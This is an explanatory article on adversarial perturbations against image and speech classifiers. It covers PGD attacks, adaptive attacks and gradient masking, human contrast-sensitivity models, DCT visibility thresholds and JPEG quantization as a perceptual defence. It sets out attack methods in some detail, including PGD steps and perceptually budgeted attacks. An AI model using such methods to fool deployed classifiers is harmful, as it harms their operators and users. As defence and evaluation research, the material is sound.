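# Models of human perception as limits on adversarial perturbations, and how they fare against adaptive attacks

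## Adversarial perturbations and the two uses of a model of human perception

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input that is chosen to make a machine-learning model err but leaves the input's meaning to a person unchanged. In the standard case, someone adds a faint pattern to a photograph that a neural network had classified correctly, and the network then assigns it to a different class, although people still see the same object. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, trace much of the interest in such images to a 2013 paper by Szegedy and colleagues, in which the altered picture typically looked identical to the original. An attacker can also alter a recording so that people hear one sentence and a speech recogniser transcribes another.

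The definition of an adversarial perturbation depends on what people perceive, so both attackers and defenders have borrowed models of human perception, many of which engineers first developed to compress images and sound.

### Definition, budget and the standard attack

Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, write the usual definition as three conditions. Take a classifier F, an input x of class c, a distance D and a threshold ε. The altered input x̂ is an adversarial example if

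F(x) = c, F(x̂) ≠ c, and D(x, x̂) ≤ ε.

The perturbation is the difference δ = x̂ − x. An untargeted attacker accepts any wrong answer, while a targeted attacker wants a particular one, such as the transcription "unlock the front door".

The third condition uses a computed distance in place of a person's judgement, because an attack may try thousands of candidate images and nobody can show each one to a viewer. The set of changes that the condition permits is the perturbation budget. Most work measures the size of a change with an Lp norm of δ: L0 counts the altered pixels, L2 is the Euclidean length, and L∞ (l-infinity) is the largest change to any single value. A digital image usually stores each colour value of a pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255, so an L∞ budget of 8/255 lets the attacker raise or lower every value at once by up to 8, about 3% of the full range.

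Within the budget the attacker searches for the most damaging change. The usual method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put forward as the strongest attack that uses gradients alone. For an L∞ budget it runs as follows:

1. Add a random perturbation within the budget to the original image.
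2. Compute the loss L, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse, and its gradient with respect to every pixel value. The sign of the gradient shows whether raising or lowering that value would increase the loss.
3. Move every value by a small step α in the harmful direction.
4. Clip any value that has strayed more than ε from the original back to the limit, and return to step 2.

Each PGD step computes xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ, y))), where y is the correct label. The search can end in a local maximum and miss a better attack elsewhere in the budget. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. This is good evidence that gradient methods will seldom do much better on networks like theirs, but they acknowledge that it does not rule out isolated maxima with much higher loss.

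Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget, and the figure means very little unless both are given. In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) placed JPEG compression in front of a standard ImageNet classifier and attacked the combination. Robust accuracy was 5.19% at a budget of 4/255, 0.24% at 8/255 and 0.01% at 16/255. The choice of attack matters just as much, because exact worst-case accuracy is usually intractable to compute. Every measured figure is therefore an upper bound on the true one, and a weak attack overstates the model's robustness.

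For that reason evaluators assume a capable opponent. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model and the defence completely, including the weights and any preprocessing. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) justifies this assumption with Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, that a defence should not depend on the secrecy of its algorithm. But the attacker must also use that knowledge. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one constructed after the defence is complete, which exploits the defence's details and is limited only by the threat model. A threat model states the assumptions about what the attacker wants, knows and can do.

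Rounding illustrates how a defence built on perception can look robust when it isn't. A rounding step has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so ordinary PGD gets no direction from it and stalls, even though the damaging images still exist. This is called gradient masking. An adaptive attacker replaces the zero gradient with a usable surrogate and continues the attack. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-examined thirteen published defences, nearly all of which their designers had already evaluated against some adaptive attack. They circumvented every one, mostly with attacks simpler than those the designers had tried.

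### Why a pixel-wise budget is a poor stand-in for visibility

Suppose a photograph shows a clear sky above a mass of foliage, and every pixel value in one patch of the sky is close to 200. If a fine grain raises half the values by 8 and lowers the other half by 8, neighbours that used to match now differ by 16. The grain is visible because the patch has no other structure. The same grain disappears among the edges and shadows in a patch of leaves, where neighbouring values already differ by 50 or 100.

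Both changes have an L∞ size of 8/255, and they are also the same size under L2 and every other Lp norm, because these norms depend only on δ and not on the image. Adjusting ε does not help, because an ε small enough to keep the grain hidden in the sky also rules out larger changes to the leaves that nobody would notice.

Ho and Wookey (2020), in *The Human Visual System and Adversarial AI*, reproduce a pair of photographs that makes nearly the same comparison, with identical noise more noticeable on sky than on rocks. This effect is called masking, and it occurs when other content at the same place raises the threshold for seeing something. In the laboratory measurements of *The spatial area of the normalization pool in early visual processing*, observers needed more contrast to detect a target against a background pattern of 40% contrast than against one of 15%. In *Visual masking in natural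 scenes*, observers looked for a faint striped target in patches of 30 natural images, and the contrast they needed varied with the patch's visual complexity, fineness of texture and overall luminance.

A small perturbation norm is neither necessary nor sufficient for an altered image to look like the original. Slightly rotating or shifting a small photograph leaves it looking much the same, yet in two examples that Sharif and colleagues discuss, this altered some pixel values by at least 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. They also ran three online studies in which a total of 399 participants named what images showed. In the L∞ study, no pixel value changed by more than 0.1. Participants correctly labelled 91% of the unaltered images, 79% of those from an attack steered towards structural similarity, and only 36% of those from an attack steered away from it.

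There is reason to be cautious about these numbers. The limit of 0.1 is about 25/255, roughly three times the 8/255 of the sky example, and the images were only 32 by 32 pixels. Sharif and colleagues also deliberately searched for misleading images, so their result concerns what the limit allows. They say explicitly that the adversarial examples in earlier papers may well have been imperceptible.

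The field keeps using Lp norms mostly because they are exact and quick to compute, and because two laboratories that state the same budget are testing the same thing. Carlini and colleagues concede that real attackers do not observe such limits, but argue that a model that fails against small Lp perturbations will almost certainly fail in more realistic settings too. That is a sound reason to use Lp norms as a minimum test of a classifier, but it does not justify treating ε as a measurement of what people see.

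### A budget for the attacker, a filter for the defender

An attacker can use a model of human perception to set a better limit on the perturbation. The search stays much the same, and only the constraint D(x, x̂) ≤ ε changes. *Perceptually Constrained Adversarial Attacks* (Hameed and György, 2021) replaces the norm with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the brightness, contrast and structure of two images. *Frequency-Tuned Universal Adversarial Attacks* (2020) splits the image into 64 frequency bands, from broad gradients to fine detail, and gives each band a limit derived from the just-noticeable difference, the smallest change in that band that a person can detect. Human contrast sensitivity varies with frequency, so the attacker can change some bands far more than others.

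Attacks limited by SSIM instead of L∞ can succeed far more often. Hameed and György attacked a digit classifier trained to resist PGD with an L∞ budget of 0.3. PGD at that budget succeeded on 7% of the test images, while the SSIM attacks succeeded on all or almost all of them. The SSIM attacks were not held to the 0.3 budget, so their success does not show that the network failed at the task it was trained for. In one of the published examples, the attack changed a pixel by 0.99 of the full range, and the digit remained easy to read. The network had learned to resist a set of changes that matches human vision poorly.

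The defender uses the same kind of model as a perceptual filter, a preprocessing step g that discards whatever people cannot perceive before the network f receives the input. The system then outputs f(g(x)). If g gave identical outputs for any two inputs that people cannot tell apart, f(g(x)) would equal f(g(x̂)) for every imperceptible perturbation x̂ of x, whatever weaknesses f has. To change the output, an attacker would have to make a change that people can perceive.

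A budget is an assumption about the attacker, or a limit the attacker accepts to stay hidden, and the system doesn't enforce it, whereas every input passes through the filter, however large the perturbation. If attacker and defender use the same thresholds, the filter removes roughly the changes that the budget permits. An adaptive attacker who knows about the filter will therefore exceed the thresholds, but how far is an open question.

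No useful filter can remove every imperceptible change. Any image can be turned into any other through a long series of steps, each too small to notice, so a filter that ignored every such step would have to map all images to a single output. Practical filters do something more modest. DOMPTEUR (Eisenhofer, Schönherr and colleagues, 2021), a speech recogniser built around a model of hearing, sets to zero each component of the sound that lies below the hearing threshold and leaves the others unchanged. Any slight change that an attacker makes to a loud component therefore gets through. Removing inaudible components is thus not quite the same as removing inaudible changes, and only experiments can show whether an attacker can exploit the difference.

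### Two outcomes that a defender can claim

A defender who has installed such a filter may claim that attacks fail. The evidence for this claim is robust accuracy against an adaptive white-box attack within a stated budget. Räber and colleagues report this kind of accuracy. Measuring it requires no human observers.

A defender may instead claim that attacks succeed but people notice them. Eisenhofer and colleagues openly adopt this aim for speech recognisers. They accept that adversarial examples exist and require only that people can hear them. They give the attacker full knowledge of the system and put no limit on the size of the perturbation. No system can prevent all attacks under those rules, since in the worst case the attacker can simply replace the recording with the spoken command. To succeed, the adaptive attacker had to add perturbations of 24.33 dB on average, and in a listening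 test with 355 participants, people could easily tell the results from clean recordings.

Neither result can substitute for the other. If robust accuracy at 8/255 falls to zero, the first claim fails at that budget, but this does not show whether viewers would notice the changes to the images. Similarly, a listening test in which everyone hears the noise is no evidence that the recogniser transcribed the sentence correctly. Both outcomes are compatible with the definition of an adversarial perturbation, which requires the change to preserve meaning but not to be imperceptible.

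The second claim is about people, so the evidence for it has to come from people or from a computed measure that has been checked against their judgements. In the behavioural experiment of *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019), pixel norms, SSIM and distances between a network's internal features all failed to match the point at which people just noticed a difference. LPIPS, a perceptual metric computed from network features, did better in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020), where it correlated well with what participants could perceive across several families of attack. But *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) found that imperceptible perturbations can often overturn the judgements of such metrics, so a metric that tracks human vision on ordinary distortions may stop doing so once an attacker optimises against it. The risk is greatest when a defender scores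 visibility with the same perceptual model that the filter uses, because an attacker who finds an error in that model may be able to both get past the filter and distort the score.

The participants' task also matters. Sharif and colleagues asked people to label images, which tests whether the meaning survived. People can correctly label a visibly noisy image of a dog, so high accuracy does not show that the noise was hidden. Telling an altered input from its original side by side is a different task, and so is judging whether an input is suspicious without the original. The latter is closer to the situation of someone who hears an odd noise from a loudspeaker. Ho and Wookey judged visibility themselves on 100 small images, which is enough for a proof of concept but little more.

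Even when there is solid evidence that people notice a perturbation, this protects a system only if someone is there who would object. Gilmer and colleagues describe an attacker who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match and alters the video to evade an automated copyright filter. Viewers see the odd cropping but tolerate it because they want to watch the fight. Similarly, nobody hears an audible attack on a voice assistant if the house is empty.

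## From contrast sensitivity to a visibility threshold for each frequency

A perceptual budget or filter needs a visibility threshold for each kind of pattern an image can contain, which is the strength at which people begin to see that pattern. Vision scientists have measured these thresholds with striped test patterns since the 1960s, and in the early 1990s researchers at NASA and IBM turned the measurements into a formula for compressing images. *Frequency-Tuned Universal Adversarial Attacks* uses that formula to limit an attack.

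### Measuring sensitivity with gratings

A grating is a pattern of parallel stripes whose luminance follows a sine wave around a uniform mean. Its contrast is the peak luminance minus the mean, divided by the mean. A grating that varies between 99 and 101 candelas per square metre (cd/m²) has a mean of 100 and a contrast of 1%. The experimenter varies the contrast to find the observer's threshold, which is the lowest contrast they can detect. Sensitivity is the inverse of that threshold, so an observer who can just detect 1% has a sensitivity of 100. The contrast sensitivity function (CSF) is sensitivity plotted for gratings from coarse to fine.

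The fineness of a grating has to be measured in cycles per degree of visual angle, because visibility depends on the size of the stripes on the retina. At a distance of 57 cm, one centimetre covers about one degree, so a grating with four pairs of light and dark stripes per centimetre has about 4 cycles per degree. Viewed from twice as far away, the same grating has about 8.

In *A brief history of contrast sensitivity*, Robson recalls that he and Fergus Campbell began such measurements in 1962 on an ordinary oscilloscope. In *Application of Fourier Analysis to the Visibility of Gratings*, Campbell and Robson (1968) compared sine-wave gratings with square, rectangular and saw-tooth ones. Over a wide range of frequencies, visibility depended only on the amplitude of the fundamental, the sine-wave component with the same period as the pattern. A square wave of contrast C has a fundamental of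 contrast 4C/π, about 1.27C, so people should detect it at about 79% of the contrast they need for a sine wave. This result made it reasonable to break a picture into frequency components and give each its own threshold.

A visibility threshold is a statistical convention. Watson, Solomon and colleagues (1994), in *DCT Basis Function Visibility*, showed observers two time intervals, only one of which contained a faint pattern, and asked which it was. An adaptive procedure adjusted the contrast towards the threshold, the level at which the observer answered correctly 82% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so observers often see a pattern that is exactly at threshold, and they still do better than chance slightly below it. A perturbation that stays under every threshold is therefore hard to detect but not necessarily invisible.

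### The shape of the curve and what moves it

The CSF for brightness patterns is shaped like an inverted U. *Beauty and the beholder* puts the average peak near 4 cycles per degree, with individual peaks between 2 and 6. Sensitivity drops sharply as detail gets finer and reaches its limit at about 60 cycles per degree. It falls more gently as gradients get broader, where neighbouring cells in the visual system inhibit one another.

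Textbooks often illustrate the curve with the Campbell-Robson chart, a grating that becomes finer from left to right while its contrast changes from bottom to top. The stripes seem to vanish along an arch, and many people have taken this arch for the viewer's own CSF. In *The Curve Visible on the Campbell-Robson Chart Is Not the Contrast Sensitivity Function*, Tardif, Watson and colleagues (2021) had 170 participants fit a curve to the arch and also take a standard test. They found that the arch could not replace the test.

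Unlike sensitivity to brightness, sensitivity to gratings that vary only in colour (red-green or yellow-violet) stays roughly level towards low frequencies. It also starts to fall at a much lower frequency, a quarter of that for brightness in the compression model of Ahumada, Watson and Peterson. Fine colour noise is therefore easier to hide than fine brightness noise, but this does not hold for a broad tint.

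Contrast sensitivity also depends on the amount of light. In dim conditions it grows with the square root of the light reaching the retina, so four times the light halves the threshold contrast. In bright conditions it levels off, which is known as Weber's law. Sensitivity also varies with the pattern's size and distance from the centre of gaze, and it declines with age.

Most laboratories vary only two or three of these factors at a time, and most older models covered only some of them. Ashraf, Mantiuk and colleagues (2024) fitted one model, *castleCSF*, to data from 18 studies covering colour, area, spatial and temporal frequency, luminance and distance from the centre of gaze. Its error is 3.59 decibels (dB), so its predictions are typically wrong by a factor of about 1.5. An online comparison, *CSF models as functions of spatial and temporal frequency, luminance, area and eccentricity*,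 lists errors on held-out data of 3.33 dB for castleCSF, 4.50 dB for Barten's widely used 1999 model and 10.86 dB (a factor of 3.5) for the sensitivity function of an older visible-difference predictor.

Even a perfect model of the average observer would be inaccurate for some individuals. The standard deviation between observers is about 2.5 to 4.3 dB in most of the studies that report it. All these data also come from simple patterns on a uniform background, which are quite unlike a perturbation spread over a photograph.

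### A threshold for each cosine pattern

Image compression works with square blocks, so it needs thresholds for patterns that fit into a block. The discrete cosine transform (DCT) rewrites a block of 8 by 8 pixels as a weighted sum of 64 fixed cosine patterns. Each weight, called a DCT coefficient, has two indices (k₁, k₂) that count the pattern's half-cycles across the block in each direction. Coefficient (0,0) represents the block's average brightness, (0,3) represents coarse stripes, and (7,7) represents a near-chessboard of one-pixel squares.

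Albert Ahumada and Heidi Peterson devised a formula for the visibility threshold of each coefficient in 1992. *Frequency-Tuned Universal Adversarial Attacks* reproduces it for an 8-bit image as

t(k₁, k₂) = 255 · T(k₁, k₂) / [2 · c(k₁) · c(k₂) · (L_max − L_min)]

log₁₀ T = log₁₀( T_min / [r + (1 − r) cos²θ] ) + K · (log₁₀ f − log₁₀ f_min)²

The second line is the CSF inverted. On logarithmic axes, the threshold follows a parabola with its lowest point, T_min, at the most visible frequency, f_min, and K sets how steeply it rises on either side. The first line uses the display's minimum and maximum luminance to convert the luminance threshold into the coefficient's units. The factor c is √(1/8) for index 0 and 1/2 for every other index.

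For square pixels that each span w degrees, the frequency of a coefficient is

f = √(k₁² + k₂²) / (16w)

The angle θ accounts for slanted patterns. A cosine pattern that varies in both directions is the sum of two gratings with different orientations, and the eye combines them imperfectly. When the gratings cross at right angles, as they do for (7,7), cos²θ is zero, and with r = 0.7 the threshold rises by 43%.

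The other parameters depend on the background luminance L:

| Parameter | Value in dimmer conditions | Value in brighter conditions |
|---|---|---|
| T_min, lowest threshold | (L/13.45)^0.649 × 13.45/94.7, up to 13.45 cd/m² | L/94.7 |
| f_min, most visible frequency | 6.78 × (L/300)^0.182, up to 300 cd/m² | 6.78 cycles per degree |
| K, steepness | 3.125 × (L/300)^0.0706, up to 300 cd/m² | 3.125 |

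The most visible frequency is 3.7 cycles per degree at 10 cd/m² and 5.4 on the brighter display used in the following calculation. That display ranges from 0 to 175 cd/m², has 80 pixels per inch and is 60 cm from the viewer.

1. Mid-grey, pixel value 128, has a luminance of 128 × 175/255 = 87.8 cd/m². This gives T_min = 0.928 cd/m², f_min = 5.42 cycles per degree and K = 2.87.
2. One pixel spans 0.0303 degrees, so (0,3) has a frequency of 3/(16 × 0.0303) = 6.2 cycles per degree. This is so close to f_min that the parabola adds only 2%, and T is 0.948 cd/m².
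3. Converted to coefficient units, the threshold is 255 × 0.948/(2 × 0.354 × 0.5 × 175) = 3.9.
4. Coefficient (7,7) has a frequency of 20.4 cycles per degree. The parabola multiplies the threshold by 8.9 and the slant divides it by 0.7, so T is 11.8 cd/m² and the threshold is 34.4 in coefficient units.

*Frequency-Tuned Universal Adversarial Attacks* doubles every threshold before using it as a limit, which gives 7.8 for (0,3) and 69 for (7,7). These limits apply to the strength of a whole pattern, and individual pixels change by less. A coefficient of 7.8 at (0,3) changes each pixel by at most 1.4 grey levels, and a coefficient of 69 at (7,7) changes each pixel by at most 16.5.

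An l-infinity budget doesn't reflect this difference. A budget of 8/255 allows both a (7,7) pattern and a (0,3) pattern that change pixels by up to 8 grey levels. The (7,7) pattern is just below its undoubled threshold of 8.3 grey levels, while the (0,3) pattern is at about twelve times its threshold.

### The same image from half the distance

Halving the viewing distance doubles the angle that each pixel spans and so halves every frequency. At 30 cm the doubled thresholds become:

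| Coefficient | Viewing distance | Cycles per degree | Doubled threshold | Largest pixel change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,3) | 60 cm | 6.2 | 7.8 | 1.4 |
| (0,3) | 30 cm | 3.1 | 11.3 | 2.0 |
| (7,7) | 60 cm | 20.4 | 69 | 16.5 |
| (7,7) | 30 cm | 10.2 | 12.7 | 3.1 |

A (7,7) pattern exactly at its visibility threshold when viewed from 60 cm is at 5.4 times its threshold when viewed from 30 cm. Zooming to 200% without moving has nearly the same effect if the software simply enlarges the pixels. An attacker who relies on fine-grained perturbations is therefore assuming that viewers won't move closer or zoom in.

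Finer displays help the attacker. According to Watson and colleagues, print at 300 dots per inch seen from about 23 inches (58 cm) has 120 pixels per degree. At that density, coefficient (7,7) lies at about 74 cycles per degree, beyond the limit of human resolution.

Moving closer can also hide a pattern. The threshold of (0,3) rises from 3.9 to 5.7 as the viewer moves from 60 cm to 30 cm, because 3.1 cycles per degree is below the peak frequency. Stripes with a strength of 5 would be below threshold at 30 cm and become visible as the viewer stepped back. In their 1993 version of the formula, Ahumada and colleagues hold the threshold constant below the peak frequency so that a compressed image doesn't show new flaws when someone moves away from it. They acknowledge that real sensitivity to brightness patterns falls at those frequencies.

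The thresholds for single cosine patterns come from few people. Watson and colleagues measured 30 of the 64 patterns at 16, 32 and 64 pixels per degree, with two sets of data at the lowest resolution, five at the middle one and one at the highest. The display in the worked example has about 33 pixels per degree at 60 cm and 16.5 at 30 cm. With their fitted constants, the (7,7) threshold falls by a factor of about four from 32 to 16 pixels per degree, compared with 5.4 in the formula above. The two agree on the direction and rough size of the effect, but the exact figures depend on which constants are used. Watson and colleagues also had to fit a separate peak sensitivity for each resolution, and it unexpectedly declined at the nearest distance.

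### Masking by the image itself

*Frequency-Tuned Universal Adversarial Attacks* uses the same 64 thresholds, computed for a mid-grey background, for every block of every image. Unlike an l-infinity budget, these thresholds vary with frequency, but they still allow the same perturbation in a clear sky as in a mass of leaves. Watson (1993), in *DCT quantization matrices visually optimized for individual images*, adjusts the thresholds to each block's content in two steps.

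The first step adjusts each threshold for local brightness. The eye adapts to the light in a region, and people need a larger change in luminance to notice it on a brighter background. Watson multiplies each threshold by (block mean/display mean)^0.649. A block twice as bright as the mean gets thresholds 1.57 times as high, and one with a quarter of the mean brightness gets thresholds 0.41 times as high. From the full Ahumada and Peterson formula, he estimates that thresholds can vary within an image by up to half a log unit, or a factor of about three.

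Models that work directly on pixels can disagree with Watson's rule in dark regions. *Perception Improvement for Free* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2020) uses a just-noticeable difference that depends on local brightness and texture. The brightness part allows a change of 17 grey levels at black, very little just below mid-grey, and 6 at white. Some of the disagreement may come from the units, because a display's luminance is not proportional to pixel value, and one grey level in the shadows is a very small change in light. Even so, an attacker who used this model would put the most noise in deep shadow, where Watson's rule is strictest.

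Watson's second step handles contrast masking, but only by the same pattern in the same block. For a coefficient of strength c and unmasked threshold t, the masked threshold is

m = max( t, |c|^w · t^(1−w) )

There is no masking when w = 0, and when w = 1 the threshold grows in proportion to the coefficient once the coefficient exceeds t. Watson uses 0.7 as a typical empirical value. With this value, if a block contains (0,3) stripes at ten times their threshold, adding to that coefficient becomes noticeable only above 5.0 times the normal threshold.

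An exponent of 0.7 may be too generous. A year later, Watson and colleagues measured masking between cosine patterns and obtained exponents of 0.32 to 0.40, depending on the model they fitted. With those exponents, the same stripes would raise the threshold only 2.1 to 2.5 times. A single observer, one of the paper's authors, supplied all of those data, so they hardly settle the value. But an attacker who adopts 0.7 may overestimate by a factor of about two how large a perturbation can be before people see it.

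The 1994 measurements also showed that patterns mask others of nearby frequencies, which the 1993 rule leaves out. Allowing for this nearly halved the model's average squared error, from 16.5 to 8.95. But when the image already contained a very faint trace of a pattern, the observer detected an addition to it more easily than on a blank background. Watson and colleagues left the measurements of this effect out of their fits because they doubted it would arise in natural images, where the strength of a pattern varies from block to block.

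### Many small changes at once

Each threshold applies to one pattern in one block, but an adversarial perturbation usually changes thousands of coefficients at once. More changes give the viewer more chances to notice something, so changes that are undetectable individually can be visible together.

Watson first divides each change by its masked threshold, which gives d, its size in threshold units. He then pools the changes at each frequency over all blocks with

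p = ( Σ |d|^β )^(1/β)

With β = 1 the changes add up, and with a very large β only the largest one counts. Experiments on how people combine faint patterns suggest that β is about 4. With β = 4, sixteen changes, each at half its threshold, pool to one threshold unit, since 16 × (1/2)⁴ = 1.

This is compatible with Campbell and Robson's finding that the fundamental alone determines the visibility of a square wave. The next component of a square wave has a third of the fundamental's amplitude. Where the eye is equally sensitive to both, raising the amplitudes to the fourth power makes its contribution 1/81 of the fundamental's, too small to notice in a threshold measurement. Pooling has a larger effect when many components are about equally visible.

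An image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for classifiers, has 784 blocks and so 50,176 coefficients in each colour channel. If every coefficient in a channel is exactly at its threshold and the exponent is 4 throughout, the pooled total is 50,176^(1/4), or 15.0 threshold units. *Frequency-Tuned Universal Adversarial Attacks* doubles the thresholds, which raises the total to 30.

The total of 15 depends on the exponents chosen for pooling. The exponent of 4 has experimental support for pooling over blocks. For pooling over the 64 frequencies, Watson let β go to infinity because this made his calculation much simpler, although he thought the true value was probably also near 4. His simplification reduces the total to 5.3. *Visually optimal DCT quantization matrices for individual images*, Watson's shorter account of the same method, gives the spatial exponent as between 3 and 4. An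 exponent of 3 for both kinds of pooling would raise the total to 37.

The starting thresholds are uncertain as well. Ahumada and colleagues multiply the threshold for a single block by a summation factor s, which they suggest setting to 0.25 when 16 by 16 blocks contribute to detection. With their constants and the worked example's display, the threshold of (0,3) is about 18 for one isolated block and 4.6 with that factor. The worked example used 3.9, which resembles a threshold that already allows for many blocks. Pooling it again over the whole image may therefore count the same effect twice, so 15 looks more like a high estimate than a central one.

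The limits can also be checked in pixels, without choosing an exponent. The DCT used here preserves the total squared size of a change, so the coefficient limits convert directly into a root-mean-square pixel change. If every coefficient sits at its undoubled threshold for 60 cm, that change is about 12 grey levels, whereas an l-infinity budget of 8/255 allows at most 8. A perturbation with every coefficient at threshold would stay within all 64 limits in every block and still cover a clear sky with obvious noise. Scaling it down until it pools to one threshold unit, with an exponent of 4, would reduce the root-mean-square change to about 0.8 grey levels.

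## What JPEG quantization does to a small perturbation

A JPEG encoder rounds every DCT coefficient to a multiple of a quantization step, and the steps are larger for patterns that people see less well. A defender who uses JPEG as a perceptual filter hopes this rounding will discard a perturbation along with other faint detail. Whether it does depends on the size of the perturbation and on where the image's own coefficient lies between two multiples of the step.

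### From pixels to rounded coefficients and back

ITU's *Information Technology* (1993), the International Telecommunication Union's standard for JPEG, specifies the block transform and the rounding but leaves the colour space to each application. Compression and decompression usually go through six stages:

1. Convert each pixel's red, green and blue values (R, G, B) into a brightness value, Y = 0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B, and two colour values, Cb and Cr, which measure how far blue and red depart from that brightness.
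2. Average Cb and Cr over squares of 2 by 2 pixels. This is chroma subsampling, and it means that a block of 8 by 8 colour values covers 16 by 16 pixels of the image.
3. Cut each channel into blocks of 8 by 8 values, subtract 128 from every value and compute the 64 DCT coefficients of each block.
4. Divide each coefficient S by its quantization step q and round to the nearest whole number, n = round(S/q).
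5. Pack these whole numbers into a file without further loss.
6. To decode, multiply each n by q, invert the DCT, add 128, clip the results to the range from 0 to 255, enlarge the colour channels and convert back to red, green and blue.

The transform in stage 3 is

S(k₁, k₂) = ¼ · C(k₁) · C(k₂) · Σ s(y, x) · cos[(2y + 1)k₁π/16] · cos[(2x + 1)k₂π/16]

where the sum runs over the 64 values s of the block, C(0) is 1/√2 and C is 1 for every other index. The visibility thresholds of the previous section use the same scale, so thresholds and quantization steps are directly comparable.

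Shin and Song point out in *JPEG-resistant Adversarial Images* that only the subsampling and the rounding in stage 4 necessarily lose information. A computer with enough precision can reverse the other stages exactly.

### The standard table and the quality factor

In an annex, ITU prints one table of quantization steps for brightness and one for colour. Both rest on experiments with viewers, and the annex offers them as examples that may not suit a particular application. This is the brightness table, with k₁ giving the row and k₂ the column:

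| k₁ \ k₂ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 11 | 10 | 16 | 24 | 40 | 51 | 61 |
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 14 | 19 | 26 | 58 | 60 | 55 |
| 2 | 14 | 13 | 16 | 24 | 40 | 57 | 69 | 56 |
| 3 | 14 | 17 | 22 | 29 | 51 | 87 | 80 | 62 |
| 4 | 18 | 22 | 37 | 56 | 68 | 109 | 103 | 77 |
| 5 | 24 | 35 | 55 | 64 | 81 | 104 | 113 | 92 |
| 6 | 49 | 64 | 78 | 87 | 103 | 121 | 120 | 101 |
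| 7 | 72 | 92 | 95 | 98 | 112 | 100 | 103 | 99 |

The colour table starts at 17 and rises so quickly that 51 of its 64 entries are 99.

The familiar quality factor is a convention of the software. Lane (1998), in *jcparam.c*, a source file of the Independent JPEG Group's encoder, turns a quality factor Q into a percentage that scales both tables:

scale = 5000/Q for Q below 50, and 200 − 2Q for Q of 50 or more

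The encoder multiplies every entry by this percentage, rounds to a whole number and keeps the result between 1 and 255.

| Quality factor | Scale | Step for (0,2) | Step for (0,3) | Step for (7,7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 200% | 20 | 32 | 198 |
| 50 | 100% | 10 | 16 | 99 |
| 75 (default) | 50% | 5 | 8 | 50 |
| 90 | 20% | 2 | 3 | 20 |
| 100 | 0% | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Even at quality 100, the encoder rounds to whole numbers. Encoders may use different quantization tables for the same quality factor, so a description of a defence "at quality 75" is incomplete unless it names the encoder.

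The appendix of Shin and Song has two misprints that anyone rebuilding JPEG from it needs to correct. The last entry in the seventh row of the brightness table should be 101, not 10, and the DCT constant for non-zero frequencies should be 1, not 0. As printed, that constant would erase everything except each block's average. Their scaling rule agrees with Lane's but omits the rounding and the limits, so at quality 100 it produces steps of 0, which lead to division by zero.

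### Why the step is twice the threshold

Rounding to the nearest multiple of q moves a coefficient by at most q/2. If t is the visibility threshold for that coefficient, Watson therefore sets

q = 2t

so that the largest possible error is exactly t. Any larger step could produce an error above the threshold, and any smaller one would spend storage on differences that nobody sees.

In the previous section's worked example, (0,3) had a threshold of 3.9 at a viewing distance of 60 cm, for which the formula gives a step of 7.8. At quality 50 the step is the standard table's 16, so the rounding error can reach 8, about twice the threshold. At quality 75 the step is 8, almost exactly the formula's value. This fits a remark in the annex that halving the printed steps usually makes the decoded image nearly indistinguishable from the source.

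Ahumada and colleagues computed a complete table from their threshold model, for a display with an average luminance of 40 cd/m² and about 36 pixels per degree. Some of its entries for brightness compare with the standard ones as follows:

| Coefficient | Standard step | Step from the thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 16 | 15 |
| (0,2) | 10 | 11 |
| (0,5) | 40 | 19 |
| (1,5) | 58 | 15 |
| (3,5) | 87 | 24 |
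| (7,7) | 99 | 77 |

The two tables nearly agree on broad patterns, but the standard steps are much coarser at middle and high frequencies, by a factor of up to 3.9 at (1,5). At quality 50, JPEG therefore also discards detail that is visible on this display according to the model. The standard steps do not always grow with frequency. Over the last three columns of row 3, they fall from 87 to 80 to 62, while the computed steps rise from 24 to 28 to 33.

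For fine colour patterns, however, the model would allow larger steps than the standard table, up to 290 for Cr and 739 for Cb, where the table stops at 99. This is partly because the standard's designers worked with subsampled colour, whose patterns are twice as wide on the screen, while Ahumada and colleagues used the same pixel size for all three channels.

Rounding errors pool across blocks, as perturbations do, so a step of twice the single-block threshold can still produce visible noise over a larger area. In *The Visibility of DCT Quantization Noise*, Peterson, Ahumada and Watson simulated rounding errors by repeating a cosine pattern over a grey background with a random strength in each block. Averaged over the 30 patterns they tested, the threshold for an array of 6 by 6 blocks was 26% lower than for a single block, although the single block was always at full strength and the blocks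 in the array averaged half of that. The table computed by Ahumada and colleagues already allows for this, and the standard table may do so implicitly because it is empirical.

The quality factor does not adjust for any of these thresholds. Watson calls it ad hoc, because multiplying every step by the same number does not guarantee the best appearance at a given file size. A defender who lowers the quality factor therefore makes the filter coarser without making it a better model of what people see.

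### Why quantization is not a low-pass filter

Quantization removes components that are weak compared with their step, at any frequency, and keeps the strong ones. It therefore differs from a blur, even though the largest steps belong to the finest patterns. A blur is a low-pass filter, which weakens fine patterns by a fixed proportion however strong they are.

At quality 50, coefficient (7,7), which represents the finest pattern a block can contain, has a step of 99. A value of 40 rounds to 0, removing the pattern, while a value of 200 rounds to 198 and survives almost unchanged. A value of 60 rounds to 99, so the decoded image contains more of the fine pattern than the original did. A coefficient of 4 at (0,2), one of the broadest patterns, also rounds to 0. Only chroma subsampling resembles a true low-pass filter, because averaging neighbouring colour values weakens fine colour patterns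 whatever their amplitude.

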